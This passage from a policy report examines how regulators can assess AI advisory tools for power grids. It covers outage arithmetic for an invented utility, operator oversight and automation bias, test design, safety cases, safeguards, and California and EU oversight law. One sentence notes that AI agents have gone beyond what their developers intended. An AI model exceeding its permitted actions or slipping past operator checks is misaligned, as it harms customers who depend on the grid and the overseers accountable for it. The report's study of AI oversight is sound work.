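| Uncaught errors that cut off customers (*q*) | 1 in 200 | 1 in 20 |
| Outages a year | 0.011 | 0.5 |

The total is about 0.51 outages a year, or one every two years. During a storm, an uncaught error is ten times as likely to cut off customers as at other times, because the grid has less margin to absorb it.

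Only 4% of the recommendations come during storms, but 82% of the uncaught errors and 98% of the outages do. A reviewer who sampled recommendations at random from the whole year would therefore spend nearly all their effort on those made outside storms, which account for little of the harm. The vendor could also truthfully say that 99.8% of the system's recommendations were harmless.

The same result can also look reassuring or alarming depending on the unit. One outage per roughly 45,000 recommendations sounds negligible, but the same risk expressed as an outage every two years does not. Gasiola and colleagues point out that a probability is ambiguous until the event it refers to is specified, and warn of "risk hacking" if providers may choose the method. A regulator can prevent providers from choosing a favorable unit by requiring an annual figure for the whole company, with a separate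 figure for storms.

The 50% catch rate for storms is especially doubtful. The company's operators have time to check at most 60% of storm recommendations, or 30% if calls and alarms take up half the hour. In the second case, they would catch only 30% of harmful recommendations even if they caught every one they checked, unless they recognized some of the others at a glance or knew which ones to check first.

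The calculation also omits cases where the system should have recommended something but didn't. Including them would require another event tree that starts with a dangerous condition on the grid and branches on whether the system or the operator would notice it.

### Operators without AI

An outage every two years sounds bad, but the company would also have outages without the AI. Suppose that its operators would make the same number of decisions themselves and err in 1 of 1,000 in calm weather and 1 of 100 in storms. If their errors cut off customers as often as the AI's uncaught ones do, there would be

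(21.9 × 1/200) + (10 × 1/20) ≈ 0.61 outages a year.

With AI, the company has about 0.1 fewer outages a year on average. The whole reduction comes in calm weather, when the operators and the AI check each other and outages fall from 0.11 to 0.011 a year. In storms, the company averages 0.5 outages a year with or without the AI, because the AI gives bad advice twice as often as the operators would make mistakes, and the operators catch half of that advice.

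The comparison changes if working with the AI makes operators less able to judge its advice. The evidence for such skill loss is weak, but the possibility is serious enough to include. If skill loss halved the storm catch rate to 25%, 15 of the 20 harmful storm recommendations would get through each year. Outages would rise to about 0.76 a year, and the company would be better off without the AI. The two options break even at a storm catch rate of about 40%, which is between the 30% and 60% of recommendations that operators have time to check. Skitka's students rejected about 35% of the wrong instructions they received, though they are a poor guide to how grid operators would perform.

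Skill loss would also make it harder to return to human operation. The figure of 0.61 applies to operators who have never relied on the AI. If skill loss doubled the operators' storm error rate without the AI to 1 in 50, switching it off would lead to about 1.11 outages a year, which is worse than keeping it. The possibility of skill loss is therefore a reason to hesitate before adopting the system, but not necessarily to remove it abruptly ten years later.

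Other assumptions can also reverse the result. The table changes one at a time and leaves the rest as they were.

| Change | Outages a year with AI | Outages a year without AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Operators catch 45% in calm weather instead of 90% | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Operators catch 75% in storms instead of 50% | 0.26 | 0.61 |
| Operators catch 25% in storms instead of 50% | 0.76 | 0.61 |
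| 1 in 25 storm recommendations is harmful instead of 1 in 50 | 1.01 | 0.61 |
| Without AI, operators err in 1 of 200 storm decisions instead of 1 in 100 | 0.51 | 0.36 |

The operators' error rate matters as much as the AI's, but companies are less likely to have measured it. A company that tests its AI thoroughly but assumes an error rate for its staff has measured only one side of the comparison.

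Operators without AI would also probably not make as many decisions. An operator who could properly check only 15 recommendations an hour is unlikely to work out 25 actions an hour alone. Fewer decisions would mean fewer wrong actions but also more overloads that nobody relieved. If operators made half as many decisions in storms, at the same error rate, the formula would give 0.36 outages a year, but it would leave out any outages caused by doing too little. A simulator trial that runs the same storm with and without the AI avoids this problem because it counts outages whatever their cause.

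### How bad an outage would be

Counting outages gives a village that loses power for 20 minutes in May the same weight as a city that loses heating overnight in January. The simplest correction is to estimate how much energy customers would go without. If the invented company had to cut off 400 megawatts for three hours, as it might at −15°C without imports, customers would lose 1,200 megawatt-hours. If it cut off 20 megawatts for an hour on a mild day, they would lose 20 megawatt-hours.

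Energy is an incomplete measure because it gives a hospital the same weight as a car park. A reviewer should at least note who would lose power, in what weather and for how long, and whether water pumps and telephone networks would stop too.

Outages may differ in size with and without the AI. If outages with the AI were on average about 19% larger, its advantage at the invented company would disappear. They might well be larger if one bad forecast led to several harmful recommendations in the same hour, or if a neighboring company used the same model and had no spare power to sell. They might be smaller if the AI detected the trouble earlier and operators had time to limit it.

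Expected loss is an average, so it can hide rare disasters. A thousand small outages and one regional blackout may add the same amount to expected loss, but a society recovers from them very differently. The reviewer should therefore report the worst credible outage separately, even when its probability is too uncertain to use in calculating expected loss.

### The objection of false precision

Critics can fairly say that 0.51 looks like a measurement when it is only the product of several guesses. If the reviewer is unsure whether 1 in 100 or 1 in 10 storm recommendations would be harmful, that uncertainty alone puts the estimate anywhere from 0.26 to 2.51 outages a year. Once a figure appears in an official report, people quote it without the range. A company that wants approval can also adjust each guess slightly in its own favor until the result looks acceptable, without making any single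 guess look unreasonable. The calculation also leaves out any failure nobody has thought of.

Experience could not easily settle the matter either. If outages occur independently, the invented company has about a 40% chance of at least one in a given year with the AI and 46% without it. Two otherwise identical companies, one with the AI and one without it, would need more than 400 years of records before the difference could be clearly distinguished from chance.

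These are good reasons not to announce that the AI makes the grid 16% safer, as the central figures imply, but weaker reasons to avoid numbers altogether. An agency that calls a risk "low" is also guessing its probability, but nobody can tell what the guess was or how it would change if the catch rate fell. Two officials may agree on "low" while thinking of probabilities that differ by a factor of a hundred.

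Some of the findings are also much less uncertain than the total. Outages in calm weather would have to become about 46 times as frequent to match those in storms. A lower catch rate in calm weather can't by itself reverse the comparison between having AI and not having it, because even if operators caught nothing in calm weather, the company would have the same 0.61 outages as without AI. A fall of only ten percentage points in the storm catch rate can reverse it. A reviewer with a limited budget should therefore spend it finding out what operators do in storms, whether the true total is 0.3 or 1.5.

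A reviewer can answer much of the objection by rounding the result and publishing the inputs, their ranges, and the points at which the decision would change. For the hypothetical case, a fair summary under moderate changes in the assumptions is "roughly one outage every one to four years, with no clear difference from operation without AI." An official can act on that summary, although it is less precise than a figure with two decimal places. The estimate still omits unknown failures, which calculation cannot identify.

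### The cost of not using AI

An agency that refuses or delays an AI system also takes a risk. At the invented company, refusal leads to about 0.10 more outages a year if the central figures are right, but about 0.15 fewer if skill loss halves the storm catch rate. On outages alone, refusal is better only if the agency puts the chance of that much skill loss above about 39%. An agency that gives extra weight to harm from outages during a freeze might set the threshold lower.

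Besides having outages, a company without the tool may burn more fuel because its operators keep wider margins, or pay analysts for work that software could do. The grid is also getting harder to run as wind and solar power grow, so the error rate of operators without AI may not stay at today's level. The comparison should therefore use the grid the company expects to have during the tool's lifetime.

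Published evidence on these benefits is thin. According to DHS, the 2024 assessments identified more than 150 beneficial uses of AI, which DHS grouped into ten categories such as forecasting, detecting events and planning. GAO lists the categories but doesn't estimate how many outages these uses would prevent or how much money they would save, so an agency can't use this list to offset a risk. The agency has to ask the company for its own figures and require the same standard of evidence for them as for the harms.

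Officials also face lopsided incentives. Investigators will trace the approval to them if they approve a tool that contributes to a blackout, but probably no one will ever know if they reject a tool that would have prevented one. Companies that have already paid for the software face the opposite pressure. Writing down an estimate of the risk of operating without AI makes both biases easier to notice.

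An agency can usually delay adopting a system without giving it up for good. If the invented company waited a year to learn how its operators perform in storms, it could expect about a tenth of an outage more on the central figures, and it would forgo a year of whatever savings the system offers. That is a small loss for information that could reverse the decision. If the AI were expected to prevent two outages a year, waiting would be much harder to justify, and the agency would have reason to allow limited use while it gathered the evidence.

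## Testing a system before it is approved

An agency that delays a decision to gather evidence has to choose tests that will provide that evidence. Few of the laws described earlier require an agency to approve an AI tool before a grid company uses it, so the company often makes the decision itself and needs the same tests.

### The order of tests

Testing should start where mistakes do no harm. In replay, testers feed the system data from past events and compare its recommendations with what the operators did. This is quick, and the data come from a real grid. But the company may have corrected its archive since, in which case the replay won't test how the system handles faulty readings, such as those from a stuck sensor, that misled people at the time. Testers therefore need the data as they stood at each moment.

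They also need events that the developers did not use for training. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a consultancy's report for Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), describes how a model meant to find abnormalities in medical images could instead learn to recognize the name of the hospital that supplied most of the abnormal images. Testing the model on more images from that hospital would make it look accurate.

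Replaying recorded data can't show what would have happened if the operators had followed the system's advice. If the system would have opened a different line than the operators did, the readings recorded after that point no longer apply, and testers need a simulator to work out the effects.

A simulator can also produce events the company has never experienced. The invented grid company could simulate a night at −15°C, sensor readings that stop updating or a neighbor with no power to sell, and change one detail at a time to find where the advice goes wrong. Passing these tests shows only that the system handled the events the testers thought of, on a model of the grid that may be inaccurate. According to Adelard, testers also can't assume that AI that does well on two inputs will do well on one between them. For example, the system could give good advice at −10°C and −15°C but bad advice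 at −12°C.

The next stage is shadow mode, in which the system runs on live data but its output does not affect operations. This reveals practical faults such as late readings and lost connections. For a tool that reviews maintenance requests, like California's, analysts would keep reviewing every request without seeing the tool's report. The company could then count the bad requests that the tool would have passed. A shadow trial tests the system only in the weather that occurs during the trial, so one that runs from April to September provides no evidence about winter.

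Trials with real operators in a simulator come next, followed by limited live use, for example in one district with extra checks. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) recommends stricter controls at the start if the AI's reliability is very uncertain. The company can relax some of them later if experience shows they are unnecessary. Live use is the only stage when the system's advice has real consequences, but good results over six months may only reflect the lack of a severe storm.

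### Testing operators and the AI together

A test of the model alone measures how often its advice is harmful, but customers are harmed only when operators carry out that advice. In the earlier calculation, the hypothetical company's system made 20 harmful storm recommendations a year, and operators caught half of them. If a new version made only ten, the vendor could truthfully report half as many errors. But if the ten that disappeared were the obvious ones that operators used to catch, operators would still carry out ten harmful recommendations a year, as many as before.

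According to Adelard, companies often put a person in the loop as a "liability sink", who takes the blame for problems that the AI makes hard to detect. A useful trial measures whether the person can catch those problems and act on them. Certified operators work through comparable storms, with and without the AI, in a simulator of their own control room that includes the alarms and phone calls. Testers plant harmful recommendations and count how many the operators carry out. In some sessions, testers should also freeze the AI's data or switch the AI off without warning, and measure how long the operators take to notice and take over.

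Such trials need to be fairly large. Under the earlier assumptions, the invented company is better off with the AI only if operators catch more than about 40% of harmful storm recommendations. If they caught 48 out of 96 planted errors, the true rate could plausibly be from 40% to 60%, so even a trial of that size would only just support using the AI. The range would be wider if only a few operators took part, because one person's mistakes tend to resemble each other.

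At the assumed rate of one harmful recommendation in 50, a four-hour storm session would contain two, so testers would need 48 sessions to collect 96. They could plant more in each session, but operators who meet an error every few minutes will probably be more alert than they are at work. The trial also takes place while the tool is new, and operators who have used it for three weeks may not yet rely on it as much as they would after three years.

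### How many cases are enough

Testers often report that they found no harmful output, which means little without the number of cases they examined. If a share *p* of recommendations is harmful, the chance that *n* independent ones include none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To support a claim that the true share is below *p* at 95% confidence, that chance must be no more than 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*).

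If a system produces no harmful output in 149 independent test cases, evaluators can be 95% confident that its rate of harmful output is below 1 in 50. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 cases without harmful output. The number of cases needed is roughly three divided by the target rate. An expert who spends four minutes checking each recommendation would need about ten hours for 149 and about 200 hours for 2,995.

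A system that causes harm in at least 1 in 50 cases would have less than a 5% chance of producing 149 clean cases in a row. The 95% figure comes from this calculation and is not the probability that a system is safe if it passes.

Systems that are only slightly better than the target often fail the test. Even a system with a true rate of 1 in 500 would fail the 149-case test about a quarter of the time. Testers who allow one harmful recommendation need 236 cases for the 1-in-50 target, and they must choose this rule beforehand. If they add cases after each failure until the total looks acceptable, the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

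In one project that ONR studied, the developers want AI to examine X-ray images of welds in nuclear equipment and detect 90% of serious defects at 95% confidence, which is the current industry standard. The AI could meet this target by finding 29 independent defects without a miss. The developers' test images all showed defects, so their tests couldn't measure how often the AI would flag a sound weld.

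### Why one storm is not 25 cases

The invented company's system makes 25 recommendations in one hour of a storm, but they all rely on the same weather forecast and network model, and on largely the same grid conditions. Most of the recommendations may be wrong, or all of them may be fine, depending on how accurate the forecast is. In the extreme case, the testers learn no more from 25 recommendations than they would from one.

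Statisticians have a rough correction for this. If *m* cases come from the same storm and any two of them have a correlation of *r*, they are worth about

*m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

independent cases. With a correlation of 0.2, 25 recommendations are worth about four. All 200 from an eight-hour storm are worth only about five, so staying longer in the same storm hardly helps. If the company's 40 storm hours a year came as five such storms, it would need about six years to collect the equivalent of 149 independent cases. The 0.2 is a guess, because a test that finds no errors gives no information about how errors cluster.

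Simulation is much faster. Testers can generate 149 storms that differ in weather, equipment failures and network layout, and pick one recommendation at random from each. The result applies to real storms to the extent that the simulated ones resemble them.

The nuclear regulators of Canada (CNSC), Britain (ONR) and the United States (NRC) are more pessimistic about such figures. Their *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024) states that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component, and that testing alone can't provide significant assurance for most AI systems. The formula gives an upper limit only for conditions like those in the test. After 149 clean cases from mild winters, testers know no more than before about the failure rate in a freeze. Any published result should therefore include the test conditions.

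### What NIST and the nuclear regulators ask for

In April 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced that it would write guidance, called a profile, on applying its voluntary AI risk framework to critical infrastructure. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) lists deterministic behavior, explainability, graceful degradation and fail-safe operation among the sector's strict requirements. It also calls for rigorous testing but sets no pass marks.

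A deterministic system always gives the same output for the same input, which makes tests repeatable. A system degrades gracefully if its performance declines gradually as conditions get worse. Testers can check for this by removing sensor readings one at a time and recording when the system's advice gets worse and whether staff get a warning.

A fail-safe system is one whose failure leaves things in a safe condition. That condition is hard to define for a grid, because doing nothing during a storm can be dangerous. A tool that stops making recommendations may therefore not have failed safely, even if it seems to have. FirstEnergy's alarm software also failed this way, when it stopped issuing alarms.

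In June 2026, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page still had only the concept note for the profile, and it is unclear whether a draft has been published since. A reviewer can use the four requirements to plan tests but can't yet cite the profile as a standard.

The 2024 paper by CNSC, ONR and NRC is also non-binding but is more specific about what to do when testing falls short. It sorts AI systems by how much autonomy they have and how serious a failure would be. When a failure could seriously affect safety, people need a robust way to verify the output if they have time to do so. If they don't have time, either the AI must work properly or more robust equipment must limit the damage. A storm moves the invented company's system from the first situation to the second without any change to its design.

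The three regulators prefer to rely for safety on the equipment around the AI rather than on the AI itself. They favor the simplest technology that will do the job, conventional limits on what the AI can output, and several independent layers of protection. Adelard reaches a similar conclusion because it thinks an AI component cannot currently match the reliability of conventional software.

ONR's report gives an example from nuclear waste sorting. AI would pick out certain items, and its detection performance is currently about 80%. Staff now do this by hand, with radiation checks, and have sent no waste to the wrong category. A separate detector that uses no AI would check the radioactivity of the items the AI picks. This should catch a wrong pick, but it is less clear what would catch an item the AI overlooked.

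The approach works less well for power grids. Operators can usually make a reactor safer by shutting it down, but shutting down a grid causes the blackout they are trying to prevent. Limits on the AI's output also can't stop a recommendation that stays within them but relies on a bad forecast.

Nuclear regulators have little experience of AI in critical roles. In 2024, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) reported that no company in the country's civil nuclear sector had used AI for a critical safety or security function. ONR's 2026 report on two proposed uses finds no fundamental reason why they would be incompatible with existing rules, but it is not a formal regulatory position. Both uses involve models that do a single task and stop learning once trained. Such models are easier to validate than language models. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviewed its regulations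 and more than 500 guides, and concluded in October 2024 that they could generally accommodate AI.

All three regulators also support an international exercise on AI that monitors nuclear plants for abnormal readings. The exercise concluded that explainability alone is not enough where the safety implications are high, according to the OECD NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations*. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) reports that participants proposed comparing the AI's output with fixed rules or a physics model, and preventing the AI from operating outside the conditions it was trained on. The invented company could test the second proposal by giving its demand model a temperature of −6°C, one degree colder than any in its training data, and checking whether it issues a warning.

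### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions. British nuclear regulation relies on safety cases. The law mostly sets goals and leaves the methods to the company, which must show that its risks are as low as reasonably practicable.

The invented company's main claim might be that using the system in calm weather causes no more outages than running the grid without it. To support this, the company would have to show that fewer than 1 in 1,000 recommendations are harmful, that operators catch most of the harmful ones, and that staff can run the grid when the system is off. It would present evidence for each claim, such as shadow-mode logs or simulator results, and explain why the test conditions match the conditions of use.

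This structure helps a reader quickly notice a risk with no matching safeguard, an omission that was common in the 2024 federal assessments. It also suits a technology without settled standards, because the company can propose its own evidence. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) describes current AI standards as too immature to provide a solid basis for assessment.

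Critics object that a company writing a safety case wants approval, so it can start from the conclusion that its system is safe and collect support for it. Nancy Leveson, who developed systems-theoretic process analysis, has argued that analysts should instead try to show that the system is unsafe. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people involved assumed that an aircraft with such a long record was safe anyway.

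Language models could make this worse, since they can write a plausible argument for almost any claim, but they could also help a reviewer look for objections. Using AI to develop safety cases is one of the topics for the exercise's 2026–2027 rounds (OECD NEA, 2025).

An agency can reduce bias in a company's testing by requiring the company to report every failed test and by having someone outside the project write the strongest case against approval. It can also ask what result would have made the company withdraw its application. If nobody can name one, the company probably would have gone ahead whatever the tests showed.

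### Access, independence and updates

A vendor may treat its training data and test results as trade secrets. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects intellectual property disputes when companies ask suppliers for evidence, and insists that legal accountability stays with the company that runs the nuclear site. A grid company should negotiate access to the data and test results before signing the contract, while it can still choose another supplier.

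An agency needs to run its own test cases on the exact version the company will use, and to know which conditions the training data covered and what failures the vendor has already found. The vendor can provide much of this in confidence, and the agency rarely needs the model's code. Without information about the training data, the agency can't tell whether the model has already learned the test cases. Sometimes the vendor doesn't know either. Adelard notes that many developers build on third-party models whose training data and code are of uncertain origin.

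The vendor is a good choice to run the early tests because it knows the product. Someone else should design the final tests and keep the cases secret, since a vendor that knew them could adjust the model to pass. An outside laboratory is a better choice for this, although one that depends on vendors for its income has a reason to please them. Regulators can also become too close to vendors. ONR worked with companies on its two projects, and says that a separate team will assess any later application.

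Testers need to understand both AI and the grid. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) reports that the skills to judge suppliers' AI are scarce even in the nuclear industry. Small utilities probably have less of this expertise, and could share the cost of an independent tester.

Test results apply only to the version tested. Adelard considers it infeasible in most cases to assure a system that keeps learning while in use, because the company would have to show that every possible change is safe. Ordinary updates can also invalidate earlier results, though ONR says that not every change requires a full retest. If the vendor updates its model every few weeks, an expert who spends 200 hours checking 2,995 recommendations may finish after the next version arrives. The agency should name the tested version in its approval and settle in advance who decides whether an update needs new tests.

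### Refusing, restricting or approving

An agency should reject a system if operators perform worse with it than without it in the same simulated storms and no restriction would fix this. It should also reject a system that gives confident advice based on outdated or unfamiliar data if no independent safeguard would stop the resulting harm in time. The same applies if the vendor won't allow the necessary tests, because the agency would have to approve the system on trust. One harmful recommendation in a simulator is not enough reason to reject a system, since operators also make mistakes.

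Restriction is appropriate when the evidence is good for some conditions and weak for others, which is the most likely result for the hypothetical company. On the central figures, the company has as many storm outages with the system as without it, so keeping the system off during storms until simulator trials showed a better catch rate would not increase outages on average. However, operators would have to take over manually as a storm arrived. If they were out of practice, the restriction could do more harm than good, so the trials should include this handover.

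Approval requires test evidence for every important claim in the safety case. The tests must use the installed version, and an independent party must run or check them. Operators should do at least as well with the system as without it, notice when it fails and be able to run the grid when it is off. Approval should cover only the uses the company tested. ONR says moving AI to a new use requires a fresh assessment, so good results for redispatch would not justify letting the invented company's system recommend switching.

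## Choosing safeguards

An agency that approves an AI system only for certain uses or weather usually attaches conditions, most of which are safeguards. Many safeguards look independent of the AI but rely on the same data or the same busy operator, so they can fail when the AI does. The table compares eight common safeguards.

| Safeguard | Failure it stops | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on what the AI may do | Very large or unauthorized actions | Many small harmful actions add up, or the limit blocks a large action that the grid needs |
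| Independent physics-based check | Actions that would overload equipment | It uses the same wrong forecast or network model as the AI |
| Approval by an operator | Advice that conflicts with something the operator knows | The operator has too little time or too much trust |
| Automatic return to a safe state | Use in unfamiliar conditions or on outdated data | The trigger misses the problem, or the handover comes at the worst moment |
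| Separate protection equipment | Damage to equipment and total collapse | It acts only when the grid is already in trouble, and may disconnect healthy lines |
| Staffing and drills | Approvals without checks, and slow takeovers | Staff practise for the wrong event, or managers cut the hours |
| Manual fallback | Loss of the AI system | Nobody has used it recently, or it needs data from the system that failed |
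| Second supplier | An outage or bad update at one supplier | Both suppliers use the same underlying model, cloud service or weather data |

### Where safeguards fall short

Suppose the invented grid company allowed its AI system to recommend no more than 50 megawatts of redispatch at a time. One bad recommendation could then do little harm. But 25 of them in a storm hour, all in the same direction, would shift 1,250 megawatts, more than twice the company's reserve of 600. The company would therefore also need to limit the hourly total. It would need to enforce both limits outside the AI, through account permissions or separate software, because AI agents have already gone beyond what their developers intended.

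A physics-based check uses conventional software to simulate each recommended action and reject any that would overload a line or leave the grid unable to survive the next failure. Fatigue and phone calls don't affect it, and it takes much less than the four minutes an operator needs. However, its results depend on its inputs. If it uses the invented company's faulty cold-weather forecast, it will approve actions that the real grid can't support. The company could give the check a second forecast from a simpler method and have it use the higher of the two when testing for shortages.

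The check also applies only to recommendations the AI makes, so it can't catch one that the AI should have made but didn't. A separate overload alarm, which runs even when the AI isn't running, covers that case.

An automatic return to a safe state has to keep the grid running. For the invented company, the safe state might be the schedule from its older dispatch software, with wider margins. The company could switch to that schedule when the forecast temperature drops below −5°C, the coldest in the AI's training data. If the forecast hovered around −5°C, the company might switch back and forth several times in a night, so it could wait until the forecast rises to −3°C before turning the AI back on.

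A second supplier is the easiest safeguard to overestimate. It helps if the first goes out of business or sends a faulty update. It protects much less against wrong answers if both products share a model or a data source, so a company with two suppliers should ask both what their products depend on.

A reviewer can find many shared weaknesses by listing the sensors, forecasts, network model, communication links and people that each safeguard needs. Anything that appears on more than one list is a possible source of common-cause failure. At the invented company, the AI, the physics-based check and the operator's main screen would probably all need the state estimator. Most protective relays would not, because they measure current and voltage at their own location.

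### What CISA and its partners ask for

In December 2025, CISA, Australia's cyber security agency and their partners published principles advising infrastructure owners to understand the risks of AI, consider whether they need it, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and fail-safes. A company should find out whether an established technology would meet its needs before it buys a more complex AI product. Using the established technology instead is arguably the strongest safeguard available, but it is not in the table above because it would end the AI project.

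For oversight, the agencies want companies to keep an inventory of their AI components and everything that relies on them, and to log the AI's inputs and outputs. The AI should have its own identity in those logs so that an investigator can tell its actions from a person's. Companies should limit active control by AI without a human in the loop. Where AI does change control settings, companies should add points where a person steps in, for example when another sensor gives a conflicting reading. The agencies advise caution with such systems because a problem can grow before operators notice it.

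As a fail-safe, the agencies advise that any process using AI should be able to return to conventional automation or manual control. Companies should set thresholds for switching, such as a minimum safe level of AI performance, and their emergency procedures should explain how to bypass or replace the system. The agencies also prefer designs that push data out of the control network to the AI without giving the AI standing access to that network. At the invented company, the AI would receive readings but have no route to a circuit breaker.

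A supplier should tell its customers if it discovers that its AI can give improper advice. Infrastructure owners should ask whether the product can run on their own premises or without a constant connection to the supplier, and they should control when its AI features are on.

CISA states that "ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety," meaning physical safety around the equipment. This rules out blaming the software, but the blame could still fall on whoever was on shift. The agencies ask companies to define the roles of leaders, engineers, suppliers and users in advance. A reviewer can test this by asking a company to name the person who may switch the system off at 3 a.m. and the person who decided how many operators would be there.

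The document is guidance, and following it is voluntary. It does not set figures for the thresholds or provide a test of whether an operator has time to intervene. A regulator can make the same requests binding by writing them into an order or an approval, with numbers that fit the system.

### Laws that rely on human oversight

In 2024, the Department of Energy warned of significant risks if companies deployed AI "naïvely", as Utility Dive reported, but said that human supervision often mitigates the worst risks. This is more plausible for a tool that advises an unhurried analyst than for one that sends an operator 25 recommendations an hour.

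Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight must match the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and bring the system to a stop in a safe state. Under the article, they should also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

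Article 14 does not require a person to approve every action by a grid tool, although it does require two people to confirm certain biometric identifications. A system that acts by itself could therefore comply if the person watching it can really intervene. Awareness is the weak point. A warning did not protect Skitka's students, so a note in the manual should not count as effective oversight. When the duty takes effect in December 2027, regulators will have to decide how much evidence to ask for.

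California came close to adopting a stricter rule. Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 833 would have been the first law of its kind in the United States, according to his office's *Senate Approves McNerney's Bill to Ensure Human Oversight of AI*. An early version declared an intention to ban AI from making or executing plans for critical infrastructure. By July 2025, the bill instead required a person to monitor the system in real time and to review and approve any plan or action before execution (CalMatters, *SB 833*, 2025).

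The duty would have applied to state agencies that run, oversee or control access to infrastructure. It would have covered the Department of Water Resources, which operates a large system of dams and pumps, but not California's investor-owned electric utilities. Each agency would have had to designate at least one employee to administer the oversight and take annual training.

The bill's main exception was broad. It let an agency review the AI system's actions periodically if designated staff found prior approval "substantially disruptive" to the system's operation. The bill set no schedule for these reviews, and it based the exception on disruption to the AI system, not danger to the public. An agency with the invented company's workload could have argued that 100 minutes of checks per hour disrupted the system, and dropped prior approval during storms, when nearly all the expected outages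 occur. An earlier draft had a narrower exception, for existing systems that an immediate pause would destabilize.

SB 833 would also have required an annual assessment. The staff who ran the oversight would have evaluated whether the agency complied, how well and how safely the system performed, and what could go wrong, including mass casualties or property damage above $500,000. They would also have identified changes that the oversight needed. The Department of Technology would have received a summary, which would have been exempt from public records requests, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 833* (2025).

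The Senate passed the bill 37–0 in June 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB833* (2025), and an Assembly committee approved it 15–0 the next month. It then stalled in the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which held it on August 13, 2026, according to CalMatters. The bill died when the session ended that month. Cost may have been one reason, since the committee's *SB 833* (2025) estimated that agencies might together spend tens of millions of dollars a year.

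### Does approval protect anyone?

The best-known case against laws requiring human oversight is Ben Green's *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021). Green examined 41 policy documents from around the world, 23 of which were proposed or enacted laws. He found that most research suggests people cannot reliably do what these policies ask. He also argues that the policies cause harm, because the promise of human oversight makes flawed systems look acceptable and leads agencies to adopt tools they would otherwise have rejected. When a tool fails, the vendor and the agency can blame the employee who signed off.

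At the invented company, the AI system would cause about 1.11 outages a year without operator checks and 0.51 with them, compared with 0.61 for operators working without AI. The case for adopting the system therefore depends on how many of its errors operators catch, which nobody at the company has measured. An official who approved the system after seeing only "human in the loop" in the application would be assuming that operators catch enough of them.

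Grid companies have two answers to this. First, Green was writing mostly about courts, policing and welfare, where a judge who doubts a risk score has no quick way to test it, whereas a grid operator can simulate a recommended action and see whether a line overloads. Second, oversight can be worth having even if it is unreliable, since operators who catch half of the storm errors halve the expected storm outages. But both answers depend on operators having enough time, which they don't have in a storm.

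Green would still allow government algorithms and human oversight, but he proposes that an agency first justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision. The agency would need evidence that the planned oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. For a grid company, the nearest equivalent is a public hearing before a utility commission. The process could take months, and some details of the control system would have to stay confidential for security. But the commission could publish simulator results on how many planted errors operators caught, since these would rarely help an attacker.

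A different objection is that people are too slow for some decisions. In February 2026, McNerney introduced a second bill, SB 1011, which would have covered electric and gas utilities. *California lawmaker is trying again on AI in infrastructure* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) describes it as another attempt after SB 833 stalled. SB 1011 would originally have banned utilities from using a "high-risk automated decision system" unless a person approved each outcome. The California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications pointed out in *SB 1011* (2026) that the definition would cover automatic reclosers, which disconnect a faulty power line and reconnect it if the fault clears, and valves that shut off gas after an earthquake. Waiting for a person to approve these actions could cause the fires and injuries the devices are meant to prevent.

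The bill would also have required 18 months of trials with human approval of all changes, and it did not make clear whether equipment already in use was exempt. California's municipal utilities called the requirements a "de-facto ban". Their objection to the original text had some merit, but much of the difficulty came from a definition that covered decades-old automation along with AI. A narrower definition would remove most of it.

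Some AI systems may need to act within seconds. For these, people can approve in advance which actions the system may take, much as engineers already do when they choose the settings of a relay. A learned model is less predictable than a relay, so every permitted action must be tolerable even if the model chooses the wrong one. If no such set of actions exists, a device with fixed settings is the safer choice for that task.

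The amended SB 1011 moved in this direction by requiring the state's utility commission to write standards by January 1, 2028, including standards for where in a process human review should take place. In its analysis, *SB 1011* (2026), the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses expected that the commission might have to judge uses case by case because AI models differ so much. Opponents doubted that the commission had the expertise. Even after the amendments, the California Chamber of Commerce thought the definition of AI was broad enough to include power plant controls that utilities have used for decades.

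One version of the California Legislature's *SB 1011* would require a utility to show that it kept enough staff to prevent human review from being "rendered nominal by understaffing". Other lawmakers could usefully copy this clause, because an auditor can test it with simple arithmetic. The invented company would fail because its one operator has 100 minutes of checks to do in each storm hour.

McNerney had the bill moved to the inactive file on May 28, 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1011* (2026). The governor did sign another of his bills, SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent assessments of AI safety risks, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, an announcement from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. Independent assessment is closer to what Green recommends than approval of each action, although the law concerns AI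 systems in general, not control rooms.

Operator approval is worth requiring when operators have time to check, as at the invented company in calm weather. It keeps them in practice, and they sometimes know things that no sensor reports, such as where a repair crew is working. An agency should not count approval as a safeguard during storms until the company has measured how many errors operators catch in those conditions.

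### Training or an independent check?

Arithmetic can help the invented company choose between two ways of reducing its 0.51 outages a year. It could train its operators to catch 60% of harmful storm recommendations instead of 50%. Or it could install a physics-based check that blocks 80% of all harmful recommendations before operators see them. If *b* is the share that the check blocks, the earlier formula becomes

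outages per year = *N* × *h* × (1 − *b*) × (1 − *k*) × *q*.

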